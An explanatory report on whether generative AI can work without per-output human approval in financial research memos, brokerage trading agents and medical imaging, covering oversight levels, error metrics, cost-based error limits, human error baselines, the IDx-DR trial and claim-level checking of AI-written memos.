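# When generative AI could work unsupervised in finance and medical imaging: accuracy, checking and oversight

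## What unsupervised use means and where generative AI stands

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or commands in response to an instruction. Banks, brokerages and hospitals have begun to use it for work that trained people used to do from start to finish. Analysts draft research notes with it, retail investors let it place orders, and radiologists (doctors who interpret medical images) receive draft reports from it. A person usually still approves each output before anyone relies on it. In unsupervised use, an output takes effect without this approval, though people may still monitor the system as a whole.

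### Three tasks

Analysts turn the quarterly filings of listed US companies into short memos for investors. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write such memos of 900 to 1,200 words from official documents alone, and reprinted one about the retailer Home Depot. It gives quarterly net sales of $39.7 billion, up 14.1%, takes a "constructive" view, and covers profit, cash flow and risks much as a broker's note would. But it contains errors. It lists comparable sales growth, which leaves out the effect of newly opened or acquired stores, as "not disclosed", although the company's earnings release gives a rise of 0.8%. It also gives sales of $52.8 billion, $51.8 billion and $48.6 billion for three product lines, each more than the whole company's sales for the quarter; these look like full-year figures under a quarterly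 heading. The memo reports a 0.3% fall in one of these lines, but its next sentence says that no listed driver declined.

An investment order can be as short as "Buy $200 of Ford stock", the example in Roberts (2026), *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. In late September 2026, Robinhood, a US brokerage with roughly 29 million customers, began offering them agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) that run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. With the Ford order, the customer has already made the decision and the agent only executes it. The sample instructions in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* include some that leave more to the agent. One is a standing rule to buy $100 of a stock whenever its price drops 2% or more in a day. Another asks the agent to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain.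 The model makes investment decisions in the full sense only in this last example, because it picks the companies.

A chest X-ray report is a few lines of prose about an image, such as "The lungs are clear. The heart is of normal size. There is a little fluid at the base of the left lung, unchanged since March." Radiologists used to write all of it. Palmer (2026) explains in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* that older software highlighted a spot for the radiologist to examine and write up. Vision-language models, which developers train on images together with text, instead process the whole image and draft many of the findings. Physics World reported that a team at Northwestern Medicine in Illinois has put such a tool into routine hospital use.

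### Free text against a fixed question

A generative language model produces text one fragment (a word or part of one) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next fragment from the instruction, the source material and the text so far, then selects one, appends it and repeats. Nothing in that basic procedure compares the text with the filing or the image, and a figure from the wrong column reads as smoothly as the right one. The model takes actions in the same way, by writing a command in a fixed format that other software executes, so a wrong ticker symbol that would mislead a reader in a memo buys the wrong share in a command. At Robinhood, the model and that software are connected through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside services.

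A narrow classifier answers one question that its makers fixed in advance. It takes in an image and returns a score, say 0.03 for signs of cancer in a mammogram. A threshold on that score, called the operating point, turns it into a decision. A yes-or-no decision can be wrong in two ways, as a false alarm or a miss, and a tester who has the true answers for a few thousand images can count both. Keen's *Automation, not replacement* lists two autonomous products in clinical use, and both are narrow classifiers. LumineticsCore looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, and either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another exam in 12 months. ChestLink picks out normal chest X-rays.

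A written report on the same X-ray can name the wrong lung, give the wrong size, mention a tube that is not there, leave out a fracture, or get every finding right and still draw the wrong conclusion. In financial text, an investment practitioner who read memos for Luo and colleagues found four recurring kinds of error: events from outside the reporting period, figures with the wrong size or sign, figures from the wrong row of the right document, and confusion between related concepts such as operating cash flow and free cash flow. The agents' memos held between 48 and 63 claims on average, any of which could be wrong. Counting the errors takes more work than with a classifier, because someone must first split the prose into single claims and then decide which omissions matter.

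The two kinds differ in their output, but the underlying technology can be the same. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a product that runs on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular jobs. Yet the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared it as a detection aid, software that finds suspected abnormalities and marks where they are. A tester can score a marked location almost as simply as a yes-or-no answer.

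### Four degrees of oversight

People can be involved with a system's outputs in several ways, which differ in the errors people can still stop.

| Degree of oversight | What people do | Which errors they can stop before use |
|---|---|---|
| Per-output approval | Check and sign every output before anyone uses it | Any error they notice |
| Sampled review | Check a chosen fraction of outputs, before or after use | Only errors in outputs they sampled before use |
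| Review of flagged cases only | Check the cases that the system passes to them | Only errors in flagged cases |
| Monitoring alone | Watch results, trends and limits, and halt the system if needed | None individually; they can stop further ones |

In every row but the top one some outputs take effect with nobody's approval, so all three count as unsupervised use.

Generative drafts of X-ray reports belong in the top row. *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* describes how radiologists at Mosaic Clinical Technologies review, edit and sign the models' drafts under a research protocol intended to support an application to the FDA. Financial memos belong there too, at least by design. Luo and colleagues looked at the reference agents that Anthropic publishes for financial firms, one of which turns an earnings call and filings into a draft note, and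 found every product of these agents "staged for human sign-off". Review can be looser in practice. The same paper cites field research on accountants who review AI output selectively, concentrating on the parts marked as low confidence. That is closer to review of flagged cases, and a generated memo has no such marks.

Image classifiers have moved further down the table, towards less human review. *In the Loop, On the Loop, Off the Loop* (Hughes, 2026) reports that no radiologist looks at an X-ray that ChestLink clears unless the software flags uncertainty. A mammography system from the Berlin company Vara now has European certification to work in a similar way. None of the uses described here relies on sampled review alone, as an investment firm would if it published its AI memos immediately and had an analyst read one in twenty.

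Trading agents can run under monitoring alone. Roberts describes confirmation of each trade as an option users can choose, but according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, approvals are on by default. Parkiet's *Sztuczna inteligencja będzie zarządzać kontami tradingowymi u klientów Robinhooda*, a Polish press report, adds that customers can switch them off, after which the agent trades by itself within a separate account. Monitoring is then left to the customer, since Robinhood's terms exclude any duty to supervise or audit the agents. One advertised use is an overnight strategy, though the company's own page still marks scheduled and continuous trading as "coming soon". Fixed limits automate part of the monitoring. The crypto exchange Coinbase lets users cap each trade and each 24-hour total, and set a percentage loss at which the agent stops, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase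 Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026).

The generative systems with the least oversight today are those that trade, where customers can choose to risk their own money. In medical imaging, where the patient bears the harm and someone else chooses the software, the systems that work without a human reader are classifiers that answer narrow, fixed questions.

Hughes uses the more common terms human in the loop, on the loop and off the loop. "Off the loop" can mislead, because radiologists still handle the exceptions in Hughes's own example, and people are out of the loop only for the cases that the software clears. Giving a whole product one place on the scale is also risky. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026), a proposed design for reporting software, assigns different levels of clinical risk to transcribing speech, suggesting findings and drafting the conclusion.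 A hospital could reasonably check only a sample of the transcriptions while a doctor signs the findings and conclusions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates two levels at which people intervene. At the first, a radiologist can override a single output. At the second, a clinical lead can suspend the tool, or a governance committee can restrict it to certain patients. If people only monitor the tool, they can intervene only at the second level.

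### Terms for error

A hallucination is content that the source document or image does not support. Eun Kyoung Hong, a thoracic radiologist at Stanford, gives the example of a report that refers to earlier imaging that never took place, in the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) article *AI and Chest X-Rays*. An omission is something important in the source that the output leaves out, such as a fraud inquiry that a company discloses in its filing but that is missing from the memo. The Home Depot memo had both errors, since it left out the 0.8% rise and falsely claimed that the company had not published the figure.

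To score an output, testers need a reference standard, which is the best available evidence of the truth. For a chest X-ray, this might be a CT scan of the same patient from the same day. For a memo, it is usually the filing, so "correct" means only that a claim agrees with the filing. Luo and colleagues state this limit for their own labels.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a system flags. If it flags 95 of 100 X-rays that show a collapsed lung, its sensitivity is 95%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears, so a system that clears 90 of 100 healthy chests has a specificity of 90%. Moving the operating point, the threshold for flagging a case, raises one and lowers the other. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the statements it marks as 80% certain, eight in ten should be true.

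Writers confuse precision with sensitivity, and the mistake can matter a good deal. Keen credits ChestLink with 99.9% precision in identifying normal X-rays, while Hughes gives 99.9% as its sensitivity. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 X-rays, of which 1,000 are abnormal, and software clears 5,000 of them, including 5 abnormal ones. Then 99.9% of the cleared X-rays are normal, which is the precision of the "normal" label. But the software has missed 5 of the 1,000 abnormal X-rays, so its sensitivity is 99.5%, whereas with a sensitivity of 99.9% it would have missed one.

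### Why one accuracy figure cannot settle readiness

Accuracy in the everyday sense is the share of outputs that are right. According to Vara, around 97% of breast screening exams are normal, so software that called every mammogram normal would be right about 97% of the time but find no cancer. This measure does not distinguish between kinds of error, which differ in how much harm they do, how easy they are to notice and whether they can be undone.

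A wrong revenue figure in a memo does harm if it is material, meaning important enough to change a reasonable investor's decision, and somebody acts on it. Anyone who checks the figure against the public filing will find the error, but a reader can't tell from the memo alone which of its fifty or so claims to check. The publisher can issue a correction within the hour, which helps investors who have not yet traded.

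A trading loss is easy to see, but it may be hard to tell whether the agent made a mistake. Sound decisions can lose money and poor ones can make it, so a single loss is weak evidence about the agent. Once an order has gone through, the customer cannot undo it and can only sell at the current price. The loss is limited to the money in the account, but the customer can lose all of it. Robinhood warns that this can happen and that strategies can move too fast to stop in real time.

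A missed cancer is worse than a false alarm because it can be fatal. If no radiologist opens the exam, the cancer goes unnoticed until the next screening round or the first symptoms, and the patient loses treatment time that cannot be recovered. A false alarm goes to a radiologist, who can often dismiss it on sight, although some patients will have further tests and an anxious week. A screening programme most needs to know how many errors are of each kind, which a combined total does not show.

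Disagreements about whether AI is ready to work unsupervised can be about how much harm errors cause, even when they sound like disputes about accuracy. At the RSNA's 2025 meeting, Warren Gefter of Penn Medicine argued that current models are not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough to interpret chest X-rays alone. Saurabh Jha of the University of Pennsylvania replied that doctors no longer use chest X-rays for diagnosis, so reporting them doesn't require a medical degree. In an informal poll, 68.4% sided with Gefter. Jha's argument depends on errors mattering less, presumably because a better test follows, rather than on AI making fewer of them. That is plausible for patients who will have a CT scan anyway, but not for those who don't get one because their X-ray looked clear.

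### The order of the steps

Judging whether a system is ready to work unsupervised first requires a limit for each kind of error that the people affected can accept, and a test large enough to show whether the system stays below it. Hong asks for "zero hallucination", but no finite test can demonstrate that, so someone has to choose an acceptable rate above zero. They should do so before the results are known, so that nobody can adjust the limit to fit them.

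The next step is to measure the actual error separately for financial summaries, investment decisions and image readings, because a good result on one is poor evidence about the others. Automatic checks can then remove some errors before release, and handover rules can pass doubtful cases to a person. The residual error, which remains after these steps, should be compared with the limit. It should also be compared with the results of human review in practice, because the harm from removing a reviewer depends on how many errors that reviewer catches. Legal duties come next, since a system may stay within every limit and still not be permitted to run without human sign-off. Monitoring begins once the system runs and must continue for as long as it is in use, because inputs, equipment, markets and the model itself can all change after testing.

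## Setting the acceptable error rate and the size of the test

A limit on errors can start from what review costs and how much harm it prevents. Suppose that a hospital or an investment firm pays c for each review of an output. A share p of the outputs contain a harmful error, a reviewer catches a share r of those errors, and each error that gets through does harm worth H. Without review, the average output causes harm of p × H. With review, it costs c plus the harm from the errors that the reviewer misses, which is p × (1 − r) × H. Dropping review pays only if p × H is smaller than c + p × (1 − r) × H, and this simplifies to

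p × r × H < c

The left side is the harm that review prevents on an average output. To take invented figures, if a review costs $50, an error does $20,000 of harm and a reviewer catches 70% of errors, then review prevents an average of $14,000 of harm for each faulty output. It pays for itself once more than 50 in 14,000 outputs are faulty, so the limit for p is about 0.36%, or one output in 280. If an error does only $200 of harm, as it might in an internal note that nobody trades on, the limit rises to about 36% and there is little need for a reviewer.

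The limit applies to whole outputs. Assuming that errors fall independently, a memo with 50 claims stays under 0.36% only if no more than about one claim in 14,000 is wrong in a way that does the harm H. Many wrong claims in a memo are immaterial and don't count towards the limit, so the overall error rate can be higher. A system also makes several kinds of error, each with its own p, r and H and therefore its own limit.

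Oddly, the formula gives a higher acceptable error rate when the reviewer is poor. If the reviewer catches only 10% of errors, the same figures allow an error rate of 2.5%, because a review that finds almost nothing is hardly worth paying for. But at that rate the average output does $500 of harm, and it may be better to retrain the reviewer or switch the system off. The formula only compares the system with and without its reviewer. Whether anyone should use the system at all depends on whether an output is worth more than the harm it does.

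Whoever sets the limit should record it in the test plan, along with the estimates of c, r and H used to set it, the reference standard, and how testers will count cases in which the system gives no answer.

### Where the condition fails

Because H is an average, the condition can favour dropping review even when a single error could be ruinous. Suppose trading software makes an error that costs $50 million once in a million orders. If r is 0.7 and review costs $50 per order, review prevents $35 of harm per order, so the condition favours dropping it. A firm that places 10,000 orders a day should then expect such a loss about once every 100 trading days, and the first one could bankrupt it. Capping the size of each order works better here than limiting p, because it reduces H itself.

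The condition also treats costs and harms as if one party bore them all. A hospital that drops review saves the $50, while the patient suffers most of the harm from a missed cancer. If the hospital expects to pay for only a tenth of that harm, through legal claims for instance, it will calculate a limit of 3.6%, ten times too high. One remedy is to shift liability to the manufacturer. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer of LumineticsCore, the eye-screening system formerly called IDx-DR, takes on contractual liability in place of the clinicians, and calls this arrangement exceptional. The arrangement gives the company that can reduce the errors a reason to do so, although compensation does not restore a patient's sight.

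Reviewers also introduce errors, by changing correct outputs or raising alarms about healthy patients. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) lists a British study of 186 CT scans of the colon in which a second independent reader raised cancers found from 11 to 12 and false positives from 5 to 10. The calculation can allow for this by adding the harm that reviewers cause to the cost of review. If a reviewer spoils one correct output in 1,000, and each spoiled output costs $20,000, every review costs a further $20 on average, and the limit for p in the first example rises from 0.36% to 0.5%.

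### How often people make errors

The error rate of radiologists is hard to state because most studies measure how often two radiologists disagree. Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 studies, after excluding those only on mammography, screening or the supervision of trainees, and found discrepancy rates from 0.4% to 22%. The studies' designs differ so much that this range means little without knowing how each rate was measured.

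| Cases | Second reader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,081 emergency CT scans of the head | Specialist neuroradiologists | 0.4% clinically significant errors |
| 11,222 CT, MRI and ultrasound exams | Colleagues in group peer review | 2.7% discordant |
| About 11,000 exams from six departments | A quality-control team | 4.4% disagreement |
| CT scans of the abdomen from 694 patients | A consensus panel | 7.6% errors, 2.7% clinically significant |
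| 1,071 abdominal CT scans that the first reader had selected for a second opinion | A colleague | 14% clinically important changes |
| 773 exams referred to a children's hospital | Paediatric radiologists | 22% major disagreements |

The high rates in the table come from cases already identified as difficult or sent from a general radiologist to a specialist. For ordinary work, 2% to 5% is a fairer estimate from these studies. The rate depends just as much on how an error is defined. In an American study of 512 trauma scans, a second reader disagreed with 30% of the reports, but the disagreement changed the patient's care in only 2.3%. A hospital that wants a baseline for its AI system should therefore measure its radiologists on the same kind of case as the AI, using the same definition of error.

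When two readers disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If both miss the same tumour, they agree, and the error isn't counted. Studies that use an independent reference standard can find much worse performance. In a Dutch test on 100 chest X-rays, single readers had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 92%. When two radiologists read independently and either could raise the alarm, sensitivity rose to 46% and specificity fell to 87%. This trade-off is common in double reading because such a rule combines both readers' findings, including their false alarms.

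A third reader can recover some of the loss. In a 1978 experiment, eight radiologists read 100 chest X-rays, and the researchers combined their reports in various ways. The best method was to give each disputed case to a third reader who did not know what the dispute was about, and then count the votes. This cut errors by 37% and added 19% to the cost of each error-free reading. Geijer and Geijer nevertheless conclude that hospitals should reserve systematic double reading for high-risk types of exam, because it takes so many working hours.

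In finance, the nearest baseline is how often companies have to correct their own accounts. Mayer Brown's *CAQ report on financial statement restatement trends* defines a "Big R" restatement as one that replaces published statements that the company or its auditor no longer considers reliable. A "little r" restatement corrects errors that were immaterial to the earlier accounts. PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025), a staff publication of the board that oversees US auditors, puts the rate of Big R restatements at around 3% a year from 2005 to 2024. These errors got past both the company's accountants and its auditor. The true rate must be higher, because a company can only restate errors that somebody has found.

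Audit inspections give a larger number. Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey* reports that inspectors examined 836 audits of listed companies and other public-interest entities and found at least one deficiency in 292 of them, or 35%. A deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence for the opinion, but the accounts may still be correct. Neither figure measures how often an analyst copies a number from the wrong row of a filing. A firm that wants to compare AI memos with human ones will have to check a sample of its analysts' old memos claim by claim.

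### Whether AI should match people or beat them

The argument for requiring a system only to match human performance is that if it makes no more errors than the people it replaces, and its errors are no more harmful, then patients or investors are no worse off on average and someone saves the cost of a human reader. A stricter standard would keep the worse or more expensive option in use for longer.

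However, average error rates don't show how errors cluster. Different radiologists have different blind spots, but every copy of a model has the same ones. Software also gives consistent results. In a repeat test of IDx-DR, different operators photographed 24 people with different cameras, producing 240 sets of images, and the results agreed 99.6% of the time, according to the regulatory record in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. Consistency is useful in a measuring instrument, but it means that running the software again doesn't provide an independent check. Suppose a screening method misses 10% of cases. If misses in successive years are independent, only 1% of patients with the disease are missed twice. If the method misses the same patients each time, the figure stays at 10% until their disease becomes more obvious. Real systems lie somewhere between, because both the eye and the photograph change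 from year to year.

People can repeat an error at scale too. *Restatements* (2025) uses Audit Analytics data to show that restatements by smaller US listed companies rose by 451% to 1,136 in 2021, mainly because of special purpose acquisition companies, shells that raise money to buy a private business. Many had made the same mistake in accounting for warrants, and restated after a 2021 staff statement on the subject from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The PCAOB leaves these restatements out of its 3% figure. One advantage of shared errors is that a single notice can expose all of them. Similarly, a developer can correct a model for every customer at once, provided that someone notices the fault.

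Advocates of a lower bar point to patients whom no specialist will see in time. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) note in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that fewer than half of patients with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams. The paper cites three published sensitivities for ophthalmologists, the best of which is 73%. If exactly half of patients attended and the specialist detected 73% of the disease among them, the specialist would find about 37% of all cases. A system that tested everyone at the family doctor's would need a sensitivity of only 37% to find as many. Better attendance is a realistic hope, since autonomous screening raised the completion rate among young people with diabetes to 100% in ACCESS, a randomised trial that *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* summarises.

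Radiology also has a shortage. Nancy Pham, a Stanford neuroradiologist whom Keen quotes, said that the share of US radiologists leaving their posts or the profession rose from 5.3% in 2013 to 8.5% in 2022, and that about 19% of European radiologists will retire within five years. Most head CT scans from emergency departments are normal, which makes them an obvious target for automation, but despite the shortage, Pham considers the safety bar for such a tool "incredibly high". The human error rate supports her view, since in the study of 1,081 such scans the original readers made clinically significant errors in only 0.4%.

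Much of the dispute over the acceptable error rate depends on what would happen to the patient without the system. Where a radiologist would otherwise read the image promptly, the system should beat the average radiologist by a margin, because its errors will be repeated wherever it is used. Where the alternative is a wait of months or no exam at all, a system somewhat worse than a specialist can still prevent harm. But a clinic that adopts it for that reason should keep referring the patients who already go to a specialist, because the system would give them a less accurate test.

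### IDx-DR as a precedent

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine. Staff in a doctor's office take two photographs of each retina, which no eye specialist reviews. The software then reports whether it has detected more than mild diabetic retinopathy, or that the images are too poor to assess.

Abràmoff and colleagues tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices in 2017. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, but a separate company locked the software before the start and denied IDx access to it and to the results until the data were final. The operators had never photographed an eye and had four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes and a scan of the retina's layers. Three graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin judged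 the photographs without knowing the software's answer, and their majority vote was the reference standard.

The designers discussed the thresholds with the FDA in advance. The FDA's summary gives them as 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and the published paper reports that the system exceeded both. The statistical plan was less demanding. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The designers used the higher pair as assumed values when they calculated how many people to enrol. The software detected 173 of 198 people with the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, with a lower confidence limit of 81.1%. That rules out a sensitivity below 75%, but the true figure could still be 83% or 84%, which is under the 85% threshold. The software cleared 556 of 621 people without the disease, a specificity of 89.5%, and the lower limit of 86.5%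 was above the 82.5% threshold.

Twenty-five people with the disease received a negative result, and 65 people without it received a positive one. The software missed one of the 38 people whose photographs were judged to show sight-threatening retinopathy or swelling. The paper compares the software's sensitivity with figures of 33%, 34% and 73% for ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly. Those figures come from older studies of other patients, and the trial had no comparison group of human readers. The trial therefore shows that the system met a fixed threshold, but only suggests that it beats a specialist.

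The trial also excluded people who had already been diagnosed with serious retinal disease, had received laser treatment, or complained of blurred vision or floaters, so its result applies to a narrower group. Of the 892 people who completed all procedures, the main analysis left out 40 because the reading centre had no complete grading for them and 33 because their images were too poor for the software. Ten of those 33 had the disease. Counting them as misses lowers sensitivity to 83%, but they would be safe if the clinic referred them to a specialist, as the labelling requires when a retest also fails. The researchers also calculated a worst case, which assumed that the software was wrong about all 40 ungraded people. Sensitivity was then 80.7%, still above the 75% they had to rule out.

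An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. The ten-point gap has several likely causes. The laboratory graders had looked at the same flat photographs as the software, while the Wisconsin graders had better images, which showed disease that the software's photographs did not. In the clinic, novices took the pictures and the patients were a less selected group. The choice of reference standard alone can move a result across a threshold. In a Dutch study that *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* cites, the sensitivity of IDx-DR was between 79% and 91%, depending on the grading standard.

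The software is permitted to answer one question, in adults without a previous diagnosis of retinopathy, using one model of camera. Its labelling warns that it does not look for glaucoma or any other disease. In the trial, it gave a negative result to 6 of the 11 people whose photographs showed an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma. A specialist examining those eyes might have noticed the enlargement. FDA's *TPLC*, a database page for this type of device, lists a single adverse-event report for 2025, coded as glaucoma and raised eye pressure. One report does not establish a cause, but a test of sensitivity for retinopathy cannot measure this kind of harm.

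### Autonomous eye systems since 2018

Keen's claim that LumineticsCore is the only autonomous AI product with FDA clearance is out of date. American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Autonomous diabetic retinopathy screening system* reported the clearance of a second, EyeArt. A third, AEYE-DS, has clearance for a desktop camera, and the FDA (2024) also cleared it for a handheld one. The agency cleared iHealthScreen's iPredict-DR in the same device class on 2 July 2026, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. The trial figures for EyeArt in the table come from *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings*, and those for the first AEYE-DS trial come from Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

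| System | FDA decision | People in the trial | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR (LumineticsCore) | 2018 | 819 analysed | 87% | 91% |
| EyeArt | 2020 | 942 | about 96% | about 88% |
| AEYE-DS, desktop camera | 2022 | 517 | 93% | 91% |
| AEYE-DS, handheld camera | 2024 | 317 and 362 | 92% and 93% | 94% and 89% |
| iPredict-DR | 2026 | No figures in the database entry | | |

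All of them are image classifiers for the same disease, and none writes a report. The later trials are too small to prove that the rise in sensitivity is real. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, several of whom work for the manufacturer of AEYE-DS, describe 90% as the "meaningful threshold" for accuracy and criticise IDx-DR for falling short. Their own goal for sensitivity was 82%. Their percentages imply that AEYE-DS detected 53 of 57 people with the disease in the first trial, a 95% confidence interval of 83% to 97%. One more miss would have put the lower end at about 81%, below the goal.

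Companies can test updated versions of their software on old data, which spares them a new trial for every change. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reports that Digital Diagnostics, formerly IDx, tested version 2.3 of its software on the images from the original trial, and Innolitics' *EyeArt v2.2.0* reports that Eyenuk tested EyeArt on stored data from 655 participants. But each reuse makes the test easier to pass, even without any intent to cheat, because the developers already know how earlier versions did on those patients.

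### How many cases a threshold demands

Suppose testers check n outputs and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence, which is very close to 3/n for large n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no errors in 3,000 cases, the upper bound is about 0.1%.

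Showing that a system meets the 0.36% limit from the cost example therefore takes about 840 outputs without a harmful error. If one error turns up, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the test needs about 1,330 outputs; with two errors it needs about 1,760. The testers have to choose the number in advance, because a team that keeps adding cases until the bound falls below the limit will eventually pass a system that should fail. They should also plan for more than the minimum, because a system whose true error rate is half the limit would get through 840 outputs without an error only 22% of the time. The smallest test would therefore reject most such systems, even though they meet the limit.

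At 50 claims each, 840 financial memos contain 42,000 claims, so a complete check at five minutes per claim takes 3,500 hours. Testers can't reduce this work by counting every claim as a separate case. Ten wrong figures in one memo may all come from one misread column, so they amount to little more than one piece of evidence. Similarly, the FDA's rules for retinal software don't allow a manufacturer to treat several images from one patient as independent without justification. Errors in the reference standard also limit how low an error rate the test can establish. If the people who check the claims are wrong once in 500, the test cannot establish an error rate of one in 1,000.

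Comparing AI with human readers needs a different design. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers choose a margin beforehand and test whether the AI could be worse than the readers by more than that margin. Choosing the margin means judging how much harm is acceptable, so it helps to express it as a number of patients. If 6,000 women in a million have breast cancer, a margin of five percentage points in sensitivity allows up to 300 more missed cancers.

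Halving the margin quadruples the number of diseased patients a trial needs. If both methods have a true sensitivity of s and the margin is d, each group needs about 7.84 × 2s(1 − s)/d² diseased patients for an 80% chance of success, with the usual 2.5% risk of passing a system that is worse by the full margin. At a sensitivity of 85%, that is about 800 per group for a margin of five points and 5,000 for a margin of two. Trials can use fewer patients if the software and the radiologist read the same images, because then only the cases on which they differ matter. If each new system has to be only slightly worse than the previous one, performance can slip a little with every generation, so new systems should still be compared with good human readers or a fixed floor.

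These numbers are hard to reach in screening because disease is rare. At about 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a study needs about 500,000 examinations to include 3,000 cancers. The German PRAIM study of AI in breast screening was about that size. With 3,000 cancers, researchers can measure a sensitivity near 90% to within about one percentage point. By the rule of three, they could also show that a system misses fewer than one cancer in 1,000, but only if it missed none of the 3,000. Measuring specificity takes far fewer examinations, since more than 99% of the women do not have cancer.

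One shortcut is to collect diseased cases deliberately. For part of the IDx-DR trial, the researchers recruited people with high blood sugar, who contributed 101 of the 198 cases of disease. They had planned a statistical correction for the effect on specificity. A screening programme could take 3,000 known cancers from its archive, but these would not include the cancers that everybody missed, which matter most for unsupervised use. To find those, researchers have to follow the women with a clear result until the next screening round, which takes years however many women take part.

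Every subgroup needs enough cases. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on sensitivity, but their main analysis included only 12 Asian participants, of whom about three would have had the disease at the trial's average rate. Even if the software had been right about all 12, the true error rate in that group could be as high as 22%. Differences do appear in larger subgroups. AEYE-DS did better in patients under 55 in one of its handheld trials, according to the FDA, and IDx-DR had a higher specificity in people over 65. If a group makes up a tenth of the women in a screening programme and has the same cancer rate as the rest, the programme would need five million examinations to collect 3,000 cancers from that group. A programme will usually have to accept a wider margin of uncertainty for such a group, or keep a radiologist reading its images until enough cases have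 accumulated.

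## Measuring errors in summaries of financial reports

To test whether a system stays under a limit such as one harmful memo in 280, testers need something to count, but a memo is continuous prose. Luo and colleagues developed a way to get counts from prose and applied it to 1,440 memos from four AI agents. Each agent covered 30 public companies over the 12 quarters from 2023 through 2025. The researchers ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-flash in June and August 2026.

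### From a memo to a count

For each company and quarter, the researchers first assembled a bundle of documents containing the official filing, the earnings release and, where they existed, presentations and transcripts of calls with investors. The agents wrote from this bundle, and every later check used the same one. Companies sometimes revise a figure a year later, so without a fixed bundle two careful checkers could reach opposite verdicts on the same sentence.

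Software then split the memos into 77,272 claims, including the rows of their tables. People checked 500 of these and found the boundaries right in 96% and the meaning intact in all of them. But the claims vary in size. One claim from the Home Depot memo contains five figures, including gross profit and the number of customer transactions, while others contain only one. If one of the five is wrong, the whole claim counts as wrong, but splitting it by figure would give one wrong claim and four right ones. A finer split can therefore lower the claim-level error rate without any change to the memo. The share of memos with at least one error does not depend on the split, which is a good reason to report it as well.

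Before the checking software compares a claim with a figure in the bundle, it tests whether both refer to the same company, period, measure, unit and accounting basis. US companies report some figures under GAAP, the national accounting standards, and others, such as "adjusted" earnings, under their own definitions. A company could truthfully report operating income of $4.5 billion under GAAP and $4.7 billion after adjustments, so a memo that gives $4.7 billion is wrong only if it presents this as the GAAP figure. Similarly, a difference between a quarterly figure and a full-year figure doesn't show that either is wrong.

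Each claim then receives one of five labels. The examples below come from the Home Depot memo, and the shares are the lowest and highest among the four agents.

| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Matching evidence supports the claim | Operating income was $4.5 billion, up 8.5% | 37–47% |
| Partially verified | The central statement has support, but a value or detail remains unconfirmed | There were 400.4 million customer transactions, up 7.6% | 27–42% |
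| Not applicable | An opinion or disclaimer | The investment view is constructive | 8–19% |
| Unverified | A checkable claim for which the software found no matching evidence | The average purchase was $89.11 | 5–11% |
| Refuted | Matching evidence contradicts the claim | Comparable sales growth was not disclosed | 1.2–1.8% |

Automated checking makes a test of this size affordable, because checking a memo by hand costs far more than having a model write it. Model fees ranged from about 4 cents to $1.50 per memo, while a person spending five minutes on each claim would need over four hours to check 50 claims.

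### What the refuted claims show

A refuted rate below 2% looks low partly because the total includes opinions and disclaimers, which cannot be refuted. Without them, the rates rise to between 1.3% and 2.2%. Unverified claims also do not count as errors, although some must be wrong.

The software also tends not to label claims "refuted". For example, the Home Depot memo gave three product-line figures that were each larger than the whole company's quarterly sales. The software labelled all three claims "partially verified" because it had matched one of the two figures in each. It also refuted the memo's figure for sales per square foot twice in the prose but labelled it "partially verified" in the table.

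Luo and colleagues had people review 200 refuted claims, 50 from each agent, and the reviewers agreed with 188 of the labels. This suggests that about 6% of the refuted claims are false alarms. Wrong claims that the software accepted as verified could matter far more, because there were 33,878 verified claims and only 1,063 refuted ones. If just 3% of the verified claims were wrong, the number of errors would roughly double. The researchers sampled 500 verified claims to look for such errors, but their preprint has blank placeholders where the results should be.

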